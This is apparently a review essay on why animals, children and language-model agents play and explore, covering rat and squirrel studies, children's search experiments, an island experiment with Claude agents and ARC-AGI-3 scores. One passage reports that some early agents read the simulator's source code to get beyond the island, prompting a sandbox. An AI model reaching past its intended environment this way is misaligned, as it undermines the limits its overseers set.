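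The divider still prevented the rats from grooming or huddling together, so other researchers have given young rats companions that seldom play. Bell, Pellis and Kolb (2010) compared young rats reared with an adult to those reared with other juveniles. They linked play to changes in one part of the prefrontal cortex, while changes in a neighbouring part depended on the rats' companions. Stark and Pellis (2020) found that young males paired with partners from a less playful strain grew up less socially competent. Adults and rats of another strain differ from ordinary playmates in other ways too, so neither method completely separates the effects of play from those of the companion. But both methods avoid some of the problems of rearing rats in isolation, which strengthens the case that the lack of play itself does harm.

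Pellis and Pellis report a different experiment, in which rats played at normal rates even if surgeons had removed the cortex at birth. This makes it less likely that the causation is reversed and well-developed cortexes make rats play more. Rats without a cortex are less able to adjust their play to different partners.

The results may not apply even to close relatives of rats. House mice that play more appear to be less resilient as adults than mice that play less. Pellis and Pellis point out that mice play mostly by running and jumping alone, whereas rats mostly wrestle, so the two kinds of play may train different abilities.

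### Training for the unexpected

During a play fight, a rat often loses control of its body and then regains it. In *Mammalian play*, Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001) consider this loss of control central to the function of play. They propose that play prepares mammals for sudden mishaps, such as losing balance or falling over, by letting them practice recovering physically and coping emotionally.

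If play prepares animals for mishaps, they should create mishaps for themselves. Špinka and colleagues call this self-handicapping. A playing animal deliberately relaxes control over its movements or puts itself in a weak position, then switches back to the well-controlled movements it would use in earnest. They suggest that novel or unpredictable things often prompt play, so play is related to exploration. But the animal mainly learns how to recover, which may help it in situations it has never met. A six-legged robot benefited in a similar way when its large collection of gaits helped it walk after unexpected damage.

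Špinka and colleagues derived 24 predictions from their theory of play, because a theory written after a century of observations can easily fit what people already know. They checked how far existing evidence supported the predictions and contrasted them with those of four other major hypotheses. Such predictions are most useful where the hypotheses disagree. For example, if play trains recovery from loss of control, an animal should keep looking for new ways to lose control, but if play only perfects particular movements, it has little reason to make a movement harder once it has mastered it.

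Some observations of squirrels fit the theory. In the 2004 study of motor development, young squirrels climbed larger experimental boxes as the play period went on, which suggests that they chose the most challenging play available. *Play behavior and responses to novel situations in juvenile ground squirrels* (Marks, Vizconde and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in behavioural tests, squirrels that played often showed larger gains in exploration and larger reductions in escape time than those that played least. Ryan and colleagues' results suggest that play also makes squirrels more cautious about an approaching threat. A young animal that explores more but flees sooner seems well prepared for unfamiliar places.

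These findings do not clearly favour training for the unexpected over ordinary practice, because a squirrel that has practised running and climbing should also escape faster. A better test would compare how well animals with different histories of play recover from a mishap unlike anything in their play, and then track whether those that recover better also live longer.

### Other explanations of play

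The oldest of the main rival explanations, proposed by Karl Groos in the 1890s, is that play is practice for serious behaviour. Mallpress and Špinka (2023) point out in *The practicality of practice* that an animal that needs to get better at foraging could simply forage instead, and get food at the same time. They built a mathematical model to find out when play could still be worthwhile.

At each of 200 steps in the model, a young animal forages, plays or rests. Its parent provides some food for the first 50 steps. Foraging uses 2 units of energy and yields 5 units with probability 0.7, while play uses 3 and yields none. Foraging is also more likely to raise the animal's ability, adding one point with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for play. In one version of the model, greater ability makes the animal safer from predators while it forages.

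Play can still be the better choice early in life because it is safer. An unskilled animal has a 0.5 per cent chance of dying at each step spent foraging and a 0.02 per cent chance at each step spent playing. To gain its first ten points of ability, it needs about 12.5 steps of foraging, with roughly a 6 per cent risk of death, or 20 steps of play, with a 0.4 per cent risk. Play uses 60 units of energy over that time, whereas foraging brings in about 19, so an animal can rely on play only if it has enough reserves or a parent's help.

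In Mallpress and Špinka's model, how much animals played depended on which skill play improved. When play improved foraging, it was worthwhile only in a narrow range of conditions, and changing the amount of energy that foraging used was enough to make play rare. When play improved a reproductive skill that animals could not learn by foraging, they played at every value tried for the energy that play used. The model shows that practice through play could evolve, but it is not evidence that play improves skills, because it assumes this.

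Mallpress and Špinka also assume that play is safer than foraging, which is not always true. In Harcourt's 1991 study of South American fur seals, 22 of the 26 pups that sea lions killed had been playing, although pups spent only a small share of their time playing.

The idea that play is practice does not easily explain why some animals continue to play as adults. In the Los Angeles Times' *Brown Bears Eternally Playful, Say Researchers*, Robert Fagen said that the Pack Creek bears seemed to play equally often throughout their lives. Adults may play to maintain their skills or for some immediate benefit.

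One benefit of play could be social bonding. Ryan and colleagues cite studies in which play helped young horses, dogs and geladas form lasting relationships. Sharpe found no effect of play on cohesion in meerkats, and bonding cannot explain why an animal plays alone. Play could also signal good condition to a young animal's parents or rivals, if only healthy, well-fed animals can spare the effort. Playful animals would then survive better even if play did not improve their bodies or skills.

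Burghardt's theory that animals play when they have resources to spare fits the observation that play often stops when conditions get worse. Pellis and Pellis describe a model in which such play can spread without improving any skill. An animal that draws a rival into play wastes resources, but it gains an advantage if the rival wastes more. Berghänel and colleagues (2015) found that play helped young Assamese macaques gain motor skills but slowed their growth, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that play uses only spare energy.

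Play may be a by-product of a useful tendency to explore. Jean-Baptiste Leca, a primatologist, suggested to Knowable Magazine that a young animal's need to try new things can also lead it to play when it has enough time and brainpower. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, argues that play is too common and has too many drawbacks to be a by-product, and probably has a benefit of its own. The drawbacks are smaller for animals that play only when food is plentiful and predators are far away, so that part of the argument is weaker for them.

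These explanations are compatible, and different kinds of play may have different origins. Pellis and Pellis find little evidence that the simplest play in rodents improves fitness, but more complex play seems to help with mating, and the most complex play seems to help with wider social and cognitive skills. If so, play may have begun as a by-product or a use of spare energy and later become useful in some species. If play is a by-product, an animal could also need to explore without needing to play.

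### What correlation in the wild can establish

Differences in feeding can produce a misleading correlation between play and survival. In a hypothetical population, half the cubs are well fed, half are hungry, and play has no effect on survival. Among the well-fed cubs, 80 per cent play a lot and 80 per cent survive. Among the hungry ones, 20 per cent play a lot and 40 per cent survive. Overall, 72 per cent of the playful cubs survive, compared with 48 per cent of the others.

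Comparing only cubs in the same condition would remove this 24-point gap if the researchers could measure condition accurately. If they judged it correctly for four cubs out of five, a gap of about 18 points would remain. Fagen and Fagen's adjustments for condition and food therefore make a causal effect more plausible but do not establish it.

Adjusting for condition can also hide a real benefit of play. *The Role of Play in the Social Development of Grey Seal* suggests that contact with its mother during play may help a pup gain weight, and heavier pups may be more likely to survive their first year. If so, comparing only pups of equal weight would remove part of play's effect on survival. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring condition before most of the play takes place.

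Random assignment avoids both problems, but survival experiments need many animals. Researchers would need nearly 400 animals in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in survival from 50 to 60 per cent. Ryan and colleagues had about 40 in each group. Mallpress and Špinka expect the long-term benefits of play to be weak and delayed, so even a large field study could miss them.

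A correlational study can also compare only the amounts of play that occur in the population. Pellis suspects that young rodents need only a little play for normal brain development, and Marks and colleagues raise a similar possibility for squirrels. If a little is enough, a field study will find that animals that play more do no better, even though complete deprivation would do harm. This could reconcile Sharpe's results with the rat experiments, although the two concern different species and different abilities. Testing whether play is necessary would require comparing ordinary animals with animals that never play, and many wild populations may contain no such animals.

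## Experiments with children

Researchers can give children a task whose best solution is known, and so measure what the children gain or lose by exploring. Biologists can rarely do this with wild animals. Many recent experiments bear on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's hypothesis that a long, protected childhood gives people time to explore before they have to support themselves.

### Childhood as an early, broad search

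Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while children in foraging societies take at least 15 years. Until then, adults have to feed them, and a four-year-old's brain alone uses more than 60 per cent of the child's energy at rest. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, proposes that this long dependence divides learning between two stages of life, with children exploring and adults exploiting what they learned as children. Young children are impulsive, easily distracted and bad at planning. Gopnik suggests that these traits, which would handicap an adult, help a child learn while others provide food and protection.

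Honeybee scouts explore for the rest of the colony. When the same person both explores and uses what is found, the explorer gets the benefit, so nobody can leave the exploring to others as the copiers in Rogers's model do. Gopnik expects long childhoods mainly in species whose environments vary. Chickens can look after themselves soon after hatching and mature quickly, which suits a predictable environment.

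Gopnik compares childhood to simulated annealing, a search method named after the heating and slow cooling of metal. It works as follows:

1. The search starts with any solution and a high "temperature", T.
2. It makes a small random change to the solution.
3. If the change is an improvement, the search keeps it. If the new solution is worse by an amount Δ, the search keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T).
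4. It lowers T slightly and returns to step 2.

A change that makes the solution worse by 1 is accepted 90 per cent of the time when the temperature T is 10, 37 per cent of the time when T is 1, and about once in 22,000 times when T is 0.1. The search can therefore cross valleys in the fitness landscape at high temperatures, before cooling leaves it climbing the nearest peak. Gopnik adds that the learner finds out during the hot stage what general kinds of solution exist, which is close to the thesis that broad sampling reveals a landscape's shape.

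The analogy between childhood and simulated annealing is a reason to begin with a broad search, but it does not show that any particular childhood is long enough. The standard proof that annealing finds the highest peak requires the temperature to fall no faster than a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of steps. On that schedule, the temperature at step 1,000 would not halve until step 1,000,000.

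Childhood may also be long because a large brain takes a long time to grow, or because children need the time to learn hunting and other skills from adults. Gopnik's account, unlike these, predicts that children will sometimes learn better than adults because they search more widely. She argues that they try a wider range of actions, which brings in new data, and consider a wider range of hypotheses.

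### Searching a grid for rewards

Meder, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Development of directed and random exploration in children*, tested 102 children aged four to nine at museums in Berlin. Each child saw a grid of 64 tiles on a tablet and could tap 25 times in a round. A tapped tile turned a shade of red, and darker shades were worth more. Tiles near each other had similar rewards. With every tap, the child could try a new tile or return to a known one. Children who collected more reward received more stickers.

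*Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) combines data from 52 of these children, 79 people in an earlier experiment and 150 new participants, for a total of 281 people aged five to 55. Because the two papers share data, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate experiments would provide.

A child may tap an untried tile at random or because its reward is uncertain. To separate these, both teams fitted a model with three parts. In Giron and colleagues' version, the first part predicts the reward m(x) of every tile x, and the variance v(x) of that prediction, from the tiles already tapped. The influence of one tile on another falls with the distance between them:

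k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2λ²).

A larger λ means that the child generalises further from each result. The second part adds a bonus for uncertainty, as the upper confidence bound rule does for a bandit learner, and the third turns the scores into probabilities of choice:

q(x) = m(x) + β√v(x)

p(x) ∝ exp(q(x)/τ).

Here β measures directed exploration and τ measures random exploration. Suppose a familiar tile has a predicted reward of 0.6 and an uncertainty √v of 0.1, while an untried tile has a predicted reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.4. If β is 0 and τ is 0.03, a child takes the untried tile about 3 per cent of the time. Raising β to 0.5 increases this to 84 per cent, while raising τ to 0.3 instead increases it to 42 per cent. Over many choices the two kinds of exploration look different, because a random explorer also returns to tiles it knows to be poor.

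Random exploration fell sharply with age in Meder and colleagues' experiment, but even the youngest children also sought out uncertain tiles. In the larger sample, random exploration levelled off at about the age of eight and directed exploration at about nine, while generalisation increased until about 13. This fits the earlier experiment in Eric Schulz and colleagues' *Searching for Rewards Like a Child Means Less Generalization* (2019), where children aged seven to 11 explored no more randomly than adults but did more directed exploration.

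Children explored more than adults, as Gopnik predicts, but they gained nothing from it in this task. The five- and six-year-olds tried more tiles and returned less often to good ones, so their average reward fell towards the end of a round. The best tile they found was also worse than the one older participants found. Giron and colleagues call this overexploration.

The youngest children, aged five and six, mostly tapped tiles next to their last choice, whereas Gopnik describes a hot search as bouncing around the space. The share of longer jumps hardly changed with age.

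Giron and colleagues suggest that the search for a good learning strategy cools during development, with large changes to λ, β and τ in childhood and smaller ones later. They calculated the average reward for a million combinations of the three parameters, then started several optimisation algorithms from the youngest children's values. The best algorithm followed a path similar to the human one until adolescence, and none reliably beat adults aged 25 to 55. The resemblance only modestly supports the analogy, since many abilities improve quickly in childhood and then level off. The data also come from different people at each age, not from the same people as they grew up.

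The task leaves out the main benefit of exploration in Gopnik's hypothesis, which is that a child can use a discovery years later. Each round used a new grid and ended after 25 taps, so a discovery was of no use even in the next round. A bad tap also lost very little. Giron and colleagues mention earlier work with a similar grid but risky outcomes, in which people put safety first when exploring.

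### Rules that adults missed

Gopnik's laboratory has found tasks in which children do better than adults. In one, participants watched a box that lit up and played music when certain blocks were on it. Some saw evidence that single blocks activated the box, and others saw evidence that it needed a combination. They then watched a demonstration with new blocks, which fitted either rule, and had to activate the box themselves. Children and adults did equally well when single blocks worked, but children were substantially better at choosing a combination when the box needed one. Gopnik and colleagues found the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru.

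In a second experiment, participants saw evidence that two characters' behaviour depended on the situation. For example, both approached a trampoline and both avoided a diving board. Preschoolers attributed the behaviour to the situation, while six-year-olds and adults still tended to attribute it to personality.

Different prior expectations could explain these results even if children do not search more broadly. Experience teaches adults to expect certain rules, so they may consider an unusual rule but reject it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence is ten times as likely if the box needs a combination as if it does not. An adult who initially gave that rule a 5 per cent chance should now give it about 34 per cent, while a child who began at 30 per cent should now give it about 81 per cent. Only the child would answer correctly, even if both had considered the same hypotheses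 and reasoned perfectly.

Openness to unusual hypotheses does not simply decline with age either. In a later study, teenagers were much less likely than younger children to infer the unusual rule about the box, but more likely than school-aged children or adults to infer the unusual explanation of behaviour. Gopnik treats adolescence as a period of renewed exploration, particularly of social life.

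A third task tests exploration through action more directly. Participants chose whether to put each of a series of blocks on a machine, knowing that some blocks earned a reward and others caused a loss. The rule depended on two features, so that, for example, black striped blocks caused a loss, while white striped and black spotted ones earned a reward. After a single loss, adults tended to assume that all black blocks were bad and avoided them, so they never saw the evidence that would have corrected this belief. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

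The adults' belief is a decoy in Slivkins and colleagues' sense, because it fits every result the adults' choices produce. But learning the rule is useful only if the child acts on it. Suppose the four combinations of colour and pattern are equally common, black striped blocks lose one point and all others gain one. Someone who avoids every black block gains two points per four blocks offered. A child who uses all four kinds also gains two, because the black striped block cancels the extra point from the black spotted one. To gain three, the child must learn the rule and then avoid only the black striped blocks. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children Are More Exploratory and Learn More Than Adults in an Approach-Avoid Task*, also conclude that children may explore more than adults and that this affects what they learn.

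Protection may make such exploration easier. Gopnik describes experiments in which young rats chose to approach a cue that led to a shock rather than a cue that gave no information, especially when their mother was present. Other researchers have since found that a parent's presence has a similar effect on preschoolers.

These experiments are good evidence that children can escape some traps that catch adults. They are weaker evidence about learning in general, because Gopnik presents them as exceptions to the usual result that adults do better. Children are also worse than adults at making useful new tools, which requires thinking of ideas but also choosing a promising one and carrying it out.

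### Play that becomes more varied with age

In *The elaboration of exploratory play*, Pelz and Kidd (2020) found that children's play becomes more varied with age. This is the opposite of what we would expect if children begin with a broad search and narrow it as they grow. Pelz and Kidd gave 105 children, aged from 22 months to 12 years, a tablet game about cooking for monsters. The children could choose among eight foods and several ways of preparing and seasoning them, with no instructions and no score to aim for.

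Pelz and Kidd measured variety by compressing a record of each child's first five minutes of play. A repetitive record compresses into a smaller file. The sequence ABCABCABC, for instance, uses three actions equally often but compresses well because its pattern repeats. Older children's play was less repetitive after adjusting for the number of touches, and they discovered more new items per touch.

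Random tapping compresses badly, so a child with a large file is not necessarily exploring well. But the youngest children did not have the largest files, as they should have if they had simply been the most random. Age accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in complexity, and children of the same age differed widely. Pelz and Kidd suggest that older children can hold more in memory and so need less repetition to learn what an action does.

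*Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (Colantonio, Bass and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same trend in 662 play sessions from 432 children aged 3 to 11. The sessions came from five studies in which children opened envelopes of small toys, found the functions of an on-screen toy or chose science facts to hear. The researchers classified what a child did after each action as staying with the same item, switching to another or ending the session. For example, if a child presses a fan button twice, presses a light button three times and stops, the record contains three stays, one switch and one end, which gives estimated probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

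Across all the sessions, older children switched more and stayed less, but the correlations with age were small (0.16 for switching and −0.18 for staying). They came mainly from the on-screen toys, where the correlation between age and switching was 0.29. Neither switching nor staying changed significantly with age for the envelopes or the science facts. With the on-screen toys, older children also tried more of the possible actions and later remembered better how the toys worked.

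Colantonio and colleagues suggest that the conflicting results depend on what children expect and how hard the task is. Children and adults probably have similar expectations about which button on a strange toy will do something, so nothing discourages adults or older children from trying every button, and their better memory helps. When a task has an unusual rule, adults' expectations lead them to ignore it, so children appear to search more broadly. On the grid, it is hard to work out which of 64 tiles would be most informative, so young children may choose at random.

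This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. A direct test would give children and adults the same toy and vary only how misleading their expectations were. Neither study of play included adults, so variety could still increase during childhood and decline later. The age at which variety peaks may also depend on the task. In *Toddlers strategically adapt their information search*, younger toddlers' search patterns were far simpler than adults', while older toddlers' were slightly more complex.

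Infants can explore selectively. Chu and Schulz describe experiments in which 11-month-olds saw an object appear to pass through a wall or float in the air. The infants tended to bang the first kind of object and drop the second, which are suitable tests of solidity and weight. When researchers revealed a hole in the wall, infants lost this interest in the object.

### Needless effort in play

Chu and Schulz observed that children at play make needless effort, which efficient exploration does not explain. In one experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds had to fetch a pencil or a box of stickers. They could take a pencil from a cup or from high on a wall. They could walk straight to the stickers or follow a spiral path on the floor, which one child walked five times. When the experimenter asked for help, 18 per cent of the children chose a harder way, compared with 66 per cent when she suggested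 a game with the same target.

The children were efficient within the limits they had set themselves. Every child who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who did not run straight to the stickers stayed on the spiral.

In another experiment, a ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of 12 drawers on the other. Finding it takes 4.25 tries on average if you start with the single drawer and 9.75 if you start with the 12. Some children had a similar task with buttons, one of which played music. When four- and five-year-olds needed the ball or the music for a toy, only about a quarter started with the larger set. When they were choosing where to play hide-and-seek, 60 per cent chose the larger set in the first version and 75 per cent in a repeat. Most of them could say that the smaller set was easier.

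The second comparison is less clear than the first, because hide-and-seek with one drawer is hardly a game, and the children may have understood that a game needs some difficulty. Three-year-olds usually chose the larger set in both conditions, and most could not identify the easier set, so their choices do not show that they deliberately took on extra effort.

Chu and Schulz suggest that play lets children try different ways of exploring. A learner who always makes the move that seems most informative, given what they already know, may never discover a better way to search. A child who sets an arbitrary goal or an unnecessary rule has to make new plans, and some of these may later be useful for real problems. Novelty search is a partial parallel, since it found routes through mazes by ignoring the goal. But Chu and Schulz call their idea speculative, and their experiments did not test whether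 the children who took the harder way learned more or were better at solving problems later.

### Pretend play and development

Psychologists have tested more directly whether pretend play improves later abilities. *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development* (Lillard et al., 2013) reviewed this research and compared three possibilities. Pretend play might be crucial to development, be one of several activities that help, or merely accompany something else that helps, such as an attentive adult.

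The review found little good evidence that pretend play is crucial. Other activities could also improve children's reasoning, and there was no convincing evidence that pretending helped them solve problems. Some reported benefits for creativity and for understanding other people's minds did not reappear when the experimenters didn't know which children had been in the play group. This suggests the experimenters' expectations had influenced the earlier results. For language and emotional control, the studies were too weak to decide among the three possibilities.

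Weak evidence for a benefit does not show that pretend play has none, and Lillard and colleagues called for better experiments. Their review covered only pretend play, so it does not rule out benefits from physical play or from exploring unfamiliar objects.

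## Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools and sees the results. The model has learned a great deal from human writing, so it enters a new environment knowing what towers, games and gravity are. Unless someone retrains it, the agent can learn about the environment only by keeping text, such as notes on what it has tried, and rereading it.

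### Thirty hours on an island without a task

Psychologists have struggled to show that free play improves children's later abilities. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment on machines, which researchers can copy exactly and whose memories they can edit.

Each agent was the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7 and controlling a body on a simulated island. The island had raised platforms, a high point called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received a text list of every object's position, size, shape and colour, but no images. It could move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. Cloos and colleagues also built in a rule for the agents to discover, that a hard enough impact from the rock creates new cubes.

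Thirteen agents started under identical conditions and each spent 30 hours on the island with no task or score. A program began each session with the word "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, the program told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the program cleared each agent's working context and reset the island. Only the agent's own files carried over, mainly a log of events and notes on facts and techniques.

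The agents climbed, stacked cubes, drew figures on the ground, bowled the rock at cubes and tested the island's physics. They soon began to spend their time differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the latest in its thirtieth. Another agent drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly and a sailboat, and never stepped onto a raised platform.

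Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play: rules the agent made up, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals it was not strongly committed to. In one episode, an agent recorded 50 cycles of juggling two cubes. It then noticed that the run had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw takes to rise and fall, so it had mostly been grabbing cubes it had just released. Although nothing required it to, the agent cancelled the record and completed ten genuine cycles in 30.7 seconds.

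This behaviour fits the definition of play for software, because no assigned task required it and failure did little harm. An agent that fell off the island reappeared at its starting point, and the ring that one agent threw into the sea was back within the hour. However, another language model identified and rated the episodes of play, which makes the evidence less independent. Nobody had suggested basketball or bowling to the agents, but their knowledge of these games came from human writing.

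Each agent's workspace contained a file that described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with shorter instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, but did not test what these five had learned. The choice of model had a larger effect. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, all with the file, took up far fewer activities, and only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower.

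### What the agents had learned

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the 13 agents four one-hour tasks, each in a fresh copy of the island. They compared these agents with 13 others that had the same model and instructions but empty memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
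| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Twelve cubes make only two five-cube towers, so an agent that builds more must already know that the rock creates cubes or discover it during the test. If experience made no difference, a gap of 8 to 2 or wider would still occur in about one comparison in 25. This is modest evidence on its own, but the experienced agents also did better on two of the other tasks.

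One inexperienced agent discovered the rule about the rock during its test. It built two towers, concluded that it couldn't build more with 12 cubes, and set out to try actions it hadn't used yet. When it put down the rock, it noticed an extra cube. It threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and ended up with at least five towers. The agent escaped the local optimum of two towers by exploring after it thought it had finished.

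Experience did not clearly increase the height of the tallest tower, perhaps because an agent can learn to stack cubes well within the test hour. That would not explain why two of the experienced agents built no tower taller than four cubes, when every inexperienced agent built a taller one.

### Deleting memories

Both groups ran the same model, so any learning had to be in the files. To confirm this, Cloos and colleagues chose three experienced agents and erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from each agent's memory. They then ran the intact and edited versions five times on each task.

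Without its notes on creating cubes, one agent built an average of two towers instead of six, while its other scores stayed the same. A second agent had wrongly noted that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built significantly taller towers once this false belief was gone. Without its technique for throwing while jumping, the third agent took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. However, it put more objects on the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

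These tests are good evidence that particular notes caused particular abilities. But they cover only three agents, which the researchers selected, and five runs with the same memory are not the same as five agents that learned independently.

False beliefs can also stop an agent from collecting the evidence that would correct them. The agent that drew figures had recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts it only about two centimetres, and had advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. The other agents climbed by jumping. As long as the agent followed this advice, it could not see anything that contradicted the note, so the note worked like a decoy in a bandit problem. Written memory can make this lock-in worse, because one bad trial becomes an instruction that the agent rereads at the start of every session.

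### A throw the designers did not know about

The top of the Spire is 20 units high, and even the hardest upward throw from the ground falls just short of it. Six of the 13 agents discovered that a cube goes much higher if they throw it while jumping. Cloos and colleagues had not known that their simulator allowed this.

One agent's standing throws peaked at 19.55 units. When it threw a cube 0.2 seconds into a jump, it expected a peak of about 26 but measured 32.24. It suspected that the cube was picking up some of the agent's upward speed. A higher release point could also have raised the peak, so the agent predicted that a throw made while falling would peak lower than one made while rising. The falling throw peaked at 16.27, below even the standing throws, which a higher release point could not explain.

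The simulator's code confirms the agent's account. It gives a thrown object the velocity

v = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·b,

where s is the chosen speed (at most 10), d the direction of the throw, u the upward direction and b the velocity of the agent's body. A full-strength upward throw therefore starts at 16 units a second if the agent is standing still, 17.75 if it is rising at five, and 14.25 if it is falling at five. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had added the last term when it wrote the code for the island, although the researchers' instructions did not mention it.

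The discovery shows that exploration without a task can reveal something about an environment that neither the agents nor the designers knew. The model had probably read that objects thrown by a moving person behave in a similar way, but the agent still had to notice the anomaly, connect it to that knowledge and check it. Some early agents also explored outside the island by reading the source code that defined it, so the researchers confined later agents to a sandbox with no access to the code.

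### Experience compared with practice

The tests compared 30 hours of experience with none. No group spent 30 hours practising the four tasks, so the study shows that experience helped but not whether play helps more than practice. An agent that had practised building towers for 30 hours might have built more of them.

The study does not isolate the effect of play. The first agent in the deletion tests gained its advantage from a single fact about the rock, and a systematic survey of the island might have revealed that fact sooner than bowling and drawing did. All 13 tested agents also had the file that described them as curious. A comparison with agents that spent the same time mapping the island or practising would show whether the freedom to play has any benefit of its own.

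All the tests took place on the island where the agents had gained their experience, so the tests measure knowledge of one environment. The usual argument for play in animals, however, is that it prepares them for new situations.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 computer games that test how well an agent copes with an unfamiliar environment. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, describes the games' design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Unlike the island, each game has a goal, but the player has to find out what it is.

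The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell. At first it does not know what the keys do. It might find, for example, that one key moves a blue square, that red cells block the square, and that a level ends when the square covers a yellow cell. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine several mechanisms, so guessing rarely works.

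Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The score for a level compares the agent with these players:

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number taken by a fairly efficient human player, the upper median of those who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as this player scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so the last of five levels makes up a third of the game's score. To limit costs, the Foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the human player, when completing the level would earn only about 4 per cent.

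Only actions that affect the game count towards the score, so thinking doesn't lower it. Suppose someone who knows the rules can finish a level in ten actions, and the human player took 15, including five to learn the rules. An agent that takes 20 actions to learn the rules needs 30 in total and scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 50 to learn them scores about 6 per cent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that this penalty strongly favours planning over trial and error. The benchmark requires exploration because the goal is hidden, but it rewards agents that learn a lot from a few actions rather than agents that explore widely.

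A low action count is only a partial sign of low risk. The Foundation also interprets it as a sign of low risk because an agent that acts less is exposed to fewer hazards. However, an action that ends the game counts the same as a harmless one, so the score does not distinguish a cautious agent from a lucky one. An agent may also need extra actions to check for danger, and the formula would penalise it for them.

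### From 0.50 to 62.7 per cent

In March 2026, the best language models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The ARC Prize Foundation's revised April paper listed Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50 per cent.

The scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by the newsletter writer Alberto. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for Astra. On 28 October, the news site EconoTimes still reported that score, along with one of 99.9 per cent.

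The 99.9 per cent comes from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it retains between moves. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. That comparison treats a change of software as an improvement in the model. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent measures progress more fairly.

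The harness can greatly affect a model's score. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Sol had benefited from similar settings in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's score with these settings as 38.3 per cent. That is about five times the official 7.8 per cent, whereas OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

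Chollet accepts general-purpose settings like these as fair if they are available to every user, were not developed for the benchmark, and are reported in the results along with the cost. By that standard, the score of 99.9 per cent is a real achievement by the model and its software together. It also shows how much exploration depends on memory, since an agent gains little from a trial if it forgets what the trial revealed. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action, so Sol lost anything it had worked out but not written in its reply.

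Higher scores do not necessarily mean better exploration, because a game tests exploration only while its rules are new to the model. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning, which it said allowed more autonomous exploration and planning. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanisms, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

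Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them. ARC Prize also reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Agents can now learn some unfamiliar games in very few trials.

### Simple choices and games with strange rules

A bandit problem described in text is a simpler test of exploration without retraining. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), the prompt describes the options and lists the results so far, and the model chooses the next option. The model's weights stay fixed, so any exploration must come from how it responds to the prompt.

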